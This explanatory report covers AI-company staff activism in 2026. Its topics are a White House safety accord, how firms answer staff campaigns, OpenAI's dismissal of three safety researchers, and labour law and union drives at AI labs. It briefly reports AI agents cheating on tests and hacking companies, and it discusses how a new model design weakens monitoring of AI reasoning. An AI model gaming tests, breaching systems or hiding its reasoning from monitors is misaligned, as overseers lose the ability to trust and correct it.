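On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems could do and whether the systems followed human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

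The petitioners wanted the government to help build tools for controlling the pace of development, whereas the accord left safety largely to the companies. The accord's clause on evaluators is much closer to the first step in Amodei's essay than to the petition. The petition may have made the meeting more likely by showing that the companies' senior scientists were worried, but so did the security incidents, the resignations and Amodei's essay.

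State lawmakers had other reasons to act. On 3 September, sponsors of several AI safety laws described reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Gottheimer also described the hacking before mentioning the petition. Illinois has gone further than the White House by passing a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Encode, a non-profit that campaigned for it.

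Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. But when Trump hosted Xi Jinping later in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These are the closest either government has come to the international effort the signers requested. No public evidence connects them to the petition, and both governments had their own reasons to worry about AI agents attacking computer systems across borders.

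In his November essay, Amodei was still outlining a law to pace AI development, including speed limits to stop AI from entirely taking over the work of improving AI. The petition's main request therefore remained largely unmet. An incident hotline can help two governments avoid mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't let either check how fast the other's companies are developing AI.

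## How companies respond to staff pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the July 2026 petition at little risk, because it asked the government to act. Managers have more to lose when staff make demands of the company itself, and how they respond affects what staff try next. They may grant all or part of a demand, agree with it but do nothing, put off a decision, make the subject harder to discuss at work, or fire the organisers.

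### What each response does to the next campaign

A full concession encourages staff to try again. Google gave up Project Maven in June 2018, and by November its employees had campaigned against a censored search engine for China and walked out over sexual harassment. A concession may also lead managers to tell fewer people about the next sensitive contract, as Google did with its Pentagon agreement in 2026.

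A partial concession can divide a campaign. The organisers of the Google walkout made five demands, including an end to forced arbitration and an employee representative on the board. Google ended forced arbitration but offered no board seat. Employees who cared mainly about arbitration then had little reason to walk out again, and the organisers had to pursue the harder demands with fewer people.

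When managers endorse a demand but don't act on it, staff have nobody to argue against, at least until the company does something that contradicts the endorsement.

Delaying a response works for companies because organisers find it hard to keep people interested. In May 2024, about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August, *Time* reported that the signers had received no meaningful response. Managers had not refused the request, so employees had no decision to protest against, and some signers had presumably turned their attention to other things.

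Companies can also make it harder for employees to find out who agrees with them. In August 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged political arguments at work. In May 2025 Microsoft employees found that emails containing words such as "Gaza" were not reaching their colleagues. Microsoft said it was trying to reduce mass political emails to people who had not asked for them. Restrictions like these can stop a campaign without changing anyone's opinion, because employees cannot see how many colleagues would join.

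Dismissing an organiser removes them from the workforce and shows other staff that they could lose their jobs for organising. Companies rarely say they dismissed someone for protesting. When Google dismissed four activists in November 2019, it said they had searched for and shared internal documents outside the scope of their jobs. The four said the documents were open to all staff and that Google was punishing them for organising.

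### Seven campaigns compared

| Campaign | Main demand | Staff involved | Response | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google walkout, 2018 | End forced arbitration and reform the handling of harassment | About 20,000 | Ended forced arbitration for employees; gave no board seat | Yes |
| Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | Ethical review of a censored search engine for China, and later its cancellation | About 1,400 on the first letter | Said in July 2019 that it had ended the project | Apparently |
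| AI ethics council, Google, 2019 | Remove one member, the head of a conservative think tank | More than 2,000 | Dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it | Yes, though Google lost its outside advisers |
| Rekognition, Amazon, 2018 | Stop selling facial recognition to police | More than 450 | Kept selling until June 2020, then paused police use | Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
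| Timnit Gebru's departure, Google, 2020 | Explain how managers had treated her research, and protect academic freedom | Nearly 2,700 | Apologised for the distress and changed some procedures | Gebru did not return |
| Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon, from 2021 | End a cloud contract with Israel | About 400 on the first letter | Kept the contract; Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 | No concession |
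| Israeli military contracts, Microsoft, 2025 | End cloud and AI services to Israel's military | More than 1,000 | Dismissed several protesters, then cut off some services to one military unit | In part; other contracts continued |

The number of participants is a poor predictor of these outcomes. Google dropped an ethics council within days under pressure from about 2,000 people, but it did not reinstate Gebru, who had co-led its research on AI ethics, when even more people pressed it to. The council earned no revenue and other critics had already attacked it, so Google lost little by dropping it. Reinstating Gebru would have meant publicly overruling the executives who had just removed her.

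Outside events also explain much of how companies respond. Amazon ignored its employees' letter for two years, then paused sales of its facial recognition software to police during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Announcing the decision, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper for its reporting. Staff had been protesting for more than a year by then, which had probably made the contracts more newsworthy.

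Microsoft's case also shows that a company can dismiss protesters and still grant part of their demand. Microsoft dismissed two employees who interrupted its anniversary event in April 2025 and four more after protests in August, when some occupied Smith's office. A manager who does both may hope that staff will attribute the concession to press coverage and remember only the dismissals when they consider protesting.

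### Studies of many campaigns

Seven well-known cases can't show how often staff succeed. Three studies are broader, but none measures a success rate that managers or organisers could rely on.

Belfield's 2020 paper surveys six years of activism by the AI community, some of it aimed at governments and other researchers. He analyzes this activism both as the work of an expert community with shared beliefs and as workers bargaining with employers. He attributes the community's success to its coherent culture and the demand for its scarce skills. Both were unusually strong in the years he covers, so the paper can't show what happens when either weakens.

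*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh, Lepe and colleagues, 2022) characterises 150 documented collective actions in the technology industry and looks closely at several successful campaigns. The larger sample shows which kinds of action workers have tried and which they have neglected. The close studies are less useful for explaining success, since failed campaigns may have used the same methods.

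Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan work on a public archive called Collective Action in Tech. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), they use a decade of AI-related protests to sort workers' arguments for having a say into three kinds. Workers argue that they are subject to the system themselves, that they should control what their labour produces, or that they know the system better than anyone else because they work on it. The engineers who objected to Maven mostly made the second argument, and safety researchers usually make the third.

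The same chapter divides the reporting of harm into three steps: someone identifies the harm, someone with authority decides what to do, and the organisation responds. Collective action often begins when workers think one of the steps has failed. This model describes how disputes arise but doesn't predict who will win them.

All three studies depend on actions that somebody made public, which can badly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose staff start 100 petitions and 20 succeed. If the public hears about half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, the record will show 10 successes and 8 failures, a 56% success rate when the true rate is 20%. Some bias runs in the other direction, because managers sometimes grant a request quietly to avoid encouraging others. Dismissals also attract reporters, so failures that end in a dismissal are easier to find than petitions that a manager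 ignored.

### The dispute over monitoring at OpenAI

The clearest recent example of dismissal came around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had helped with OpenAI's side of it. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the three researchers' account, she also coined the term "pacing" that the July petition made popular.

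Before joining OpenAI, they had helped start a paper on reading models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. By the summer of 2026, they feared the method was becoming less reliable. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains one reason. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once for each piece of text it writes. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, sends some information back through earlier layers, so it can do more computation before writing anything.

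In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the amount of computation between one piece of text and the next was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researchers were more worried about what later models would do if companies competed to take the technique further.

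*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

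METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak was also talking to him, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted messaging app Signal. People at OpenAI already disagreed somewhat about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, who oversaw safety research, wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

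### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff called the three researchers, among others, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see his Signal chats with the researchers. The investigators found that some of the chats used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

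About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. It gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said he had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang said the only reason she got was that she had opened an executive's email.

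All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They do protect conversations if someone steals a phone, but they also prevent an employer from checking what an employee sent. Someone investigating a leak would have reason to find them suspicious, even if they prove nothing.

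### What the researchers asked for

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its rules while Korbak was working with METR. By their account, Balesni had kept his managers informed, and Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

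The letter makes three main requests:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety evaluators, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and avoid developments that reduce that ability further while safety depends on it.
- It should protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

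The signers' requests concerned people still at OpenAI, and they did not ask for their own jobs back. They said these employees had become afraid to do things that had been normal a month earlier.

### OpenAI's answer

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told staff in a memo on 7 October that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In a statement published two days later and reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

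The company gave reporters slightly more detail. It told NPR, KJZZ's source, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, which leaves unclear what she did wrong.

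OpenAI's agreement with the letter was narrower than the word "strongly" implies. The letter said OpenAI and its rivals "should not move forward" with developments that make their models harder to monitor. OpenAI replied that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment. A company could hold that position and still build a model that is harder to monitor if its competitors refused to commit.

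OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators partly met the letter's first request, but they came with a restriction on publishing what employees say. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that it can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. An employee can therefore point an evaluator towards a problem, but may not be able to make it public that way.

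### What nobody outside can verify

OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. The three say they never got a written explanation. They also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source.

The different reasons for the dismissals look suspicious because OpenAI fired all three researchers at the same hour. An inquiry into one leak could have turned up a different violation by each person, or could have given managers an excuse to remove three critics at once. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people.

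OpenAI's denial doesn't help much to show which explanation is right. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so staff would hear the same denial whether or not it had. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, similarly argues that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it meant to act on them. He also accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private.

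Better evidence would be the written policies in force at the time, the dates of each alleged breach, and how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The case that OpenAI retaliated would be strong if dozens of employees used Signal with outside researchers and only three critics lost their jobs. It would be weak if the three sent protected details of Astra's design to someone who had no right to them.

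Other dismissals at OpenAI have been disputed. In April 2024 the company reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* adds that he seems not to have signed the staff letter supporting Altman in November 2023.

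This history makes retaliation more plausible but doesn't prove it. Google also cited the handling of documents when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, in February 2021. People who challenge their employer often collect documents and talk to outsiders, which makes them more likely both to break information rules and to annoy managers. One would therefore expect activists to lose their jobs over information rules whether or not their employers were retaliating.

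### Pressure from Congress

On the day the firings were first reported, Congressman Greg Casar said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

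The lawmakers also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees raised their concern internally, as companies recommend, and executives overruled them on a point that later proved important.

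Casar's group asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any, and a letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply. By December, no published finding had established who was right about the dismissals.

### Whether dismissals frighten people

Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 1% chance of losing her job if she speaks frankly to an outside evaluator. Speaking has an expected cost of $30,000. If three colleagues lose their jobs and she raises her estimate to 5%, the expected cost becomes $150,000, and she could raise it even without believing that OpenAI retaliated. If she can't tell which conversations were the problem, she may avoid permitted ones as well, which is why the letter so strongly emphasized clear rules.

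Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Both have an interest in the claim, but they are also the people frightened colleagues would probably turn to.

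Mowshowitz noticed that former OpenAI employees criticised the firings under their own names while current ones said nothing publicly. Current staff had often commented in public before, and several had openly criticised the Pentagon contract in March. They may have been afraid to speak about the firings, or they may have known something that made them side with the company, so their silence does not establish a chilling effect.

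Any chilling effect did not stop all dissent. Axios still reported in late November that many OpenAI staff opposed releasing the company's strongest models. But employees can tell a reporter this anonymously, whereas an evaluator inside the company needs them to explain specific problems, often in conversations that managers know about.

### Whether dismissals create organisers

Wang urged the remaining employees to "take a stand now". In the threshold model, whether this succeeds could depend on small changes in how people react. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and the company dismisses the one who would sign first, nobody else signs unless thresholds change. If the dismissal angers the others enough to lower every threshold by one, all 99 sign. If it frightens them, their thresholds rise and nobody signs.

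Employees have both organised and resigned after outspoken colleagues left or were dismissed. After Gebru left Google, nearly 2,700 of its employees signed a letter of protest. A month later, a union for Alphabet workers went public with more than 200 members, and it soon gained several hundred more. Its founders had been preparing for about a year, so her departure can explain why some members joined but not why the union was formed. Tim Bray, a vice-president at Amazon, resigned in May 2020 because the company had dismissed staff who spoke up for its warehouse workers. Amazon said the dismissed staff had broken internal policies.

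Dismissing protesters has had mixed effects on later protest. Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus at its New York and California offices in April 2024. Google said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders. A month later, about 200 DeepMind employees still protested against military contracts, but they signed a letter rather than hold a sit-in. At Microsoft, protesters became more disruptive in the months after the first dismissals in 2025.

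These cases suggest that dismissals discourage cautious employees but can make committed ones more determined. Which effect matters more depends on what a campaign needs. A sit-in needs a few dozen people willing to lose their jobs, and a company may make some employees willing by dismissing their friends. Safety work depends on hundreds of ordinary conversations between people who want to keep their jobs, so even modest fear can damage it badly. As of December, no large petition or walkout by OpenAI staff over the three dismissals seems to have become public.

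### Secrecy as a safety measure

AI developers argue that strict rules on confidential information protect safety as well as their profits. Someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards, and someone who learns how it works may be able to build one without safeguards. The rules would have little effect if managers could not dismiss people who break them.

After the Astra leak, both sides thought that publishing the details had made AI less safe. Pachocki feared that discussion of the technique could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. The three researchers complained in their letter that The Information's article "undermined our own work" on limits across the industry.

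Anthropic applies a similar rule to METR. When it gave METR's researchers employee-like access in October, it told its staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. Evaluators may need that information to tell whether a design hides a model's reasoning. But under the rule, Anthropic employees at least know what they may not say, and they can speak freely about everything else.

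The safety argument justifies clear rules that apply to everyone, including executives, but it gives much less support to unexplained dismissals. OpenAI could have told each researcher in writing which rule they broke without revealing anything about Astra. It could also let the Safety and Security Committee, or an outside lawyer chosen by both sides, examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. Staff would then learn whether three colleagues had leaked secrets or been fired for doing what their managers asked.

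## Labour law, unions and strikes over safety

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had no union. The following month, Scott Alexander argued in an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the company might have had to be more careful if they had belonged to one. US law can protect employees who act together without a union, but mainly when they are defending their own interests as workers. Employees who act only to protect the public have a much weaker claim to protection.

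### What US law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and take other joint action for their "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and two employees acting together are usually enough to qualify. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, can order a company to reinstate employees it punished for it and pay the wages they lost. The NLRB can't fine the company, and a contested case can take years.

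In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court applied section 7 to a walkout by workers who had no union. The furnace at a Baltimore machine shop broke down on a freezing day in January 1959, and seven workers went home. The company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court held that the Act protected them even though they had made no specific demand before leaving, and that it did not matter whether walking out was wise.

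In 2004 the NLRB ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. It found that they had acted out of concern for the residents, not for their own working conditions. AI staff who warn that a model could harm the public are in much the same position.

Employees can sometimes campaign on issues outside their workplace. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter on their own time. It criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed writing an anti-union law into the state's constitution. The US Supreme Court held that employees may try to improve their position as employees through politics, but that some causes are too remote from that interest to be protected. It also suggested that a strike over something the employer can't control would have a weaker claim to protection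 than a leaflet.

The Act excludes supervisors, who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other staff. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Court also excluded managers who make and carry out company policy. The Act usually covers an engineer who chooses experiments within an assigned project, but it excludes a research chief who decides which models to build. Many of the staff who are hardest to replace therefore have the least legal protection.

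Staff can also lose protection because of how they protest. The NLRB generally does not protect partial strikes, in which people refuse one task but keep doing the rest of their job for full pay. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. AI researchers who publicly call their employer's product dangerous could lose protection in the same way.

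If a majority of a group of employees choose a union, their employer must bargain with it over pay, hours and other working conditions. The employer doesn't have to agree to anything, and many business decisions fall outside the duty to bargain. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the workers there. The US Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of that decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice that affects employment only indirectly.

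### Four safety demands under US law

No court has ruled on a strike over the safety of an AI model, so these answers are predictions from older cases.

| Demand | Are employees protected if they campaign for it together? | Would the company have to bargain over it with a recognised union? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower terms in contracts | Very likely | Probably |
| More people on the safety team | Likely if they complain about workload; doubtful if they mention only public risk | Over workload, but probably not over the size of the team |
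| A halt to research automation | Likely if they are defending their jobs | Over its effects, but probably not over the decision |
| A halt to a model release | Probably not | No |

Rules about what employees may say and what can get them dismissed are plainly working conditions. In 2023 the NLRB held that a company could break the law merely by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause. The board's position on such clauses has changed with its membership, so that ruling alone is not reliable protection for staff.

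Whether the law protects a complaint about staffing depends on the reason employees give. Suppose six people review alerts from thousands of AI agents and work every weekend. If they ask for four more colleagues because they are exhausted, the request is about their own working hours. If they say only that six reviewers can't keep the public safe, their case is closer to that of the nurses. Most petitions would probably make both arguments, and the signers would be safer if they put their workload in writing from the start.

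Automation threatens researchers' jobs, so researchers who jointly protest against it have a good claim to legal protection. Making the company bargain over the decision to automate would be harder. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB*, a 1964 case about outsourcing, Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately that employers need not bargain over a decision to invest in labour-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance*, the Court relied on his reasoning. A union could still demand severance pay, retraining or limits on layoffs, which would make automation more expensive without stopping it.

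Staff who work 80-hour weeks before a launch can protest against the hours, but that gives them little basis for demanding that the company cancel the launch, which is a product decision. US law separately protects people who stop work because their own workplace is abnormally dangerous, but a model that threatens the public does not obviously make the office more dangerous than anywhere else. Alexander similarly concedes in a footnote that a catastrophe probably counts as a workplace issue only if it would damage working conditions more than everything else.

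California's labour code forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. This might protect engineers who lobby for a law on model releases, but probably not engineers who refuse to work on a release.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

Alexander recommends that AI staff start organising without an election or formal recognition. He says two employees could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" or, more mildly, "OpenAI Research Council", and it would then be illegal for the company to dismiss people simply for belonging to the group. This is roughly right if the group deals with the company about working conditions. If it discusses only AI's consequences for humanity, it may not count as a labour organisation.

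At Google, the Alphabet Workers Union in the US already organises without general recognition. Its members rallied for job protections in July 2026, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Job security falls well within section 7.

Alexander doesn't think AI researchers need the law much, because they are so scarce that a company would negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out. He argues that they could even strike over an issue unrelated to their working conditions. They would lose their legal protection, but dismissing dozens of them would cripple the company's research and make national news.

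That is plausible for a large group of researchers who all mean it. But a campaign usually starts with two or three people, and OpenAI's October dismissals show that a developer is willing to lose three safety researchers at once, so the law matters most before the group is big enough to protect itself. A company can also permanently replace employees who strike over pay or conditions, as Alexander notes, though the strikers keep a claim to later vacancies. He doubts a developer could find enough replacements.

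He also argues that many safety issues are workplace issues, such as whistleblower protection, safety staffing and audits. The first two have good legal support. Audits are more doubtful, since an outside evaluator mainly examines the product. He thinks opposition to automation would be a popular first campaign, because it could attract colleagues who don't worry about AI risk but want to keep their jobs.

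Employees who already trust their leaders might organise too. Alexander points out that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a safety commitment if a union would investigate and protest when the company broke it. He also suggests that unions demand to know how a company divides its computing power between safety and other research. However, even a recognised US union can normally insist only on information it needs to bargain or enforce its contract, which would rarely include how computing power is divided.

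### Agreements between unions at rival companies

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for unions at different developers to work together to stop a race. In his example, OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers object, and Sam Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The researchers then call the union at Anthropic, whose members promise to strike if their company builds one.

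This answers Altman's argument, but if only Anthropic's staff promised to refuse, OpenAI could still race ahead, so OpenAI's staff would have to make an equally believable promise. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the design, but hopes the agreement would become an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

He also admits that this example "may straddle the border of legality". The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and a promise to keep a type of product off the market looks like one. Later laws exempt much union activity. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union keeps this exemption as long as it "acts in its self-interest and does not combine with non-labor groups".

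The unions could struggle to meet the first condition if they said they were acting for humanity. A 1982 case helps them somewhat. American dockworkers had refused to load goods bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Court held that this was still a labour dispute, because an employer and its own workers were arguing about whether the workers would load the goods. Federal judges therefore could not simply order them back to work. The ruling was about court orders and did not settle how antitrust law would treat such a boycott.

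In a second 1982 case, the Court found that the same boycott broke the ban on secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. In Alexander's example, each union strikes only against its own employer, so the strikes should not break this ban. A union at Google would be more likely to break it by telling staff to stop running computers for Anthropic until Anthropic abandoned a model.

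The second condition, that unions must not combine with non-labour groups, is a bigger obstacle. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union lost its exemption because it had worked with manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment out of New York City. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court said a union may not agree with one set of employers to impose terms on their competitors. Alexander suspects that the pact's legality could depend on how much it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Dario Amodei. Because both men have called for a slower pace, their companies are the most likely to accept such a pact, but their executives could also most easily turn it into an antitrust violation.

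Recognised unions get a broader exemption for bargained agreements, and Alexander suggests such unions might get both companies to negotiate together. The exemption is strongest for agreements about ordinary working conditions. In 1965 the Court let a butchers' union restrict the hours when Chicago shops sold meat, because those hours were closely tied to the butchers' own working hours. It would be much harder to show that a ban on a model design was about researchers' working conditions.

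Alexander is still enthusiastic about borderline cases because he thinks a lawsuit might not finish before AGI arrives, the publicity would help, and any sanctions would probably be weak. The last claim looks optimistic, since people injured by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses, and a delay to a leading model could cost billions of dollars. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a triple-damages judgment against individual members of a hatmakers' union. Modern law makes members harder to sue, but few researchers would want to risk a lawsuit.

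It would be safer for each union to publish its own policy, with no agreement between them and no help from executives, though each could watch what the other did. Members would still have to stop all work to have much hope of legal protection, because refusing only to build looped transformers would probably count as a partial strike.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Some employees are already getting help to organise. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, it began as an unofficial project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments".

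The coalition does not appear to have published a list of founders or a membership figure, so its strength is hard to judge. Alexander says it supports employees interested in organising and is looking into ways to do more. The coalition is not known to have called a strike or sought recognition from any company.

His contacts recommend Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice, to those who would rather leave or report wrongdoing. He warns that people who complain internally and then leak are easy to identify. Companies also check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over whether to leak it may have read it repeatedly.

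### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to unionise a leading AI developer is at Google DeepMind in London. Staff began organising in February 2025, after Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. They also objected to Israel's use of Google's technology and later to Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Steinhorn reports that the organisers stay anonymous and avoid having a leader, an approach partly inspired by Serbia's student protest movement.

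In spring 2026, 98% of voters in a ballot of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind backed a request for union recognition. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to May, while Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates it to April. Only union members took part (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), and nobody has published how many there were. The result shows that members were united, but it shows little about the views of other staff.

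In early May the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them for at least 1,000 London staff. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their wider demands:

- Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
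- Each employee should have a right to refuse work on moral grounds.

DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. One London developer said staff would discuss this if Google ignored their union in negotiations, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Hundreds had signed earlier petitions, which the developer said managers had answered with lines written by the communications team. Another researcher told Nolan that staff have leverage when they make a controversial project too costly to be worth continuing.

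Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to meet the unions through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. That gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, according to Muvija M (2026) in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*.

The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, quotes John Chadfield of the CWU saying that Google's labour relations staff had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one.

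The organisers asked all UK staff to take part in a ballot, which they expected in the coming months. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote had not yet taken place, and no result is known.

### What the ballot can decide

According to Steinhorn, the union will win if more people vote for it than against it. Under Britain's older rules, it would also have needed yes votes from 40% of the whole group. If 601 of DeepMind's 1,200 London staff vote and 301 vote yes, the union wins with the support of about a quarter of the office. The old rule would have required 480 yes votes. A narrow win would bring full legal recognition, but managers would still have reason to doubt that many people would strike.

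A recent vote at Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, should worry the organisers at DeepMind. Rockstar's UK staff rejected union recognition in November by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, although hundreds voted for it (Inquisitr, *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition*, 2026). Rockstar had dismissed 31 union members a year earlier and was about to release a major game, so its staff faced different pressures from DeepMind's.

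The legal process can also be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) shows that the union did not learn until June 2026 that it had failed. If DeepMind's case takes as long, it will finish in late 2027. By then, AI may have taken over some of the research that gives staff their leverage.

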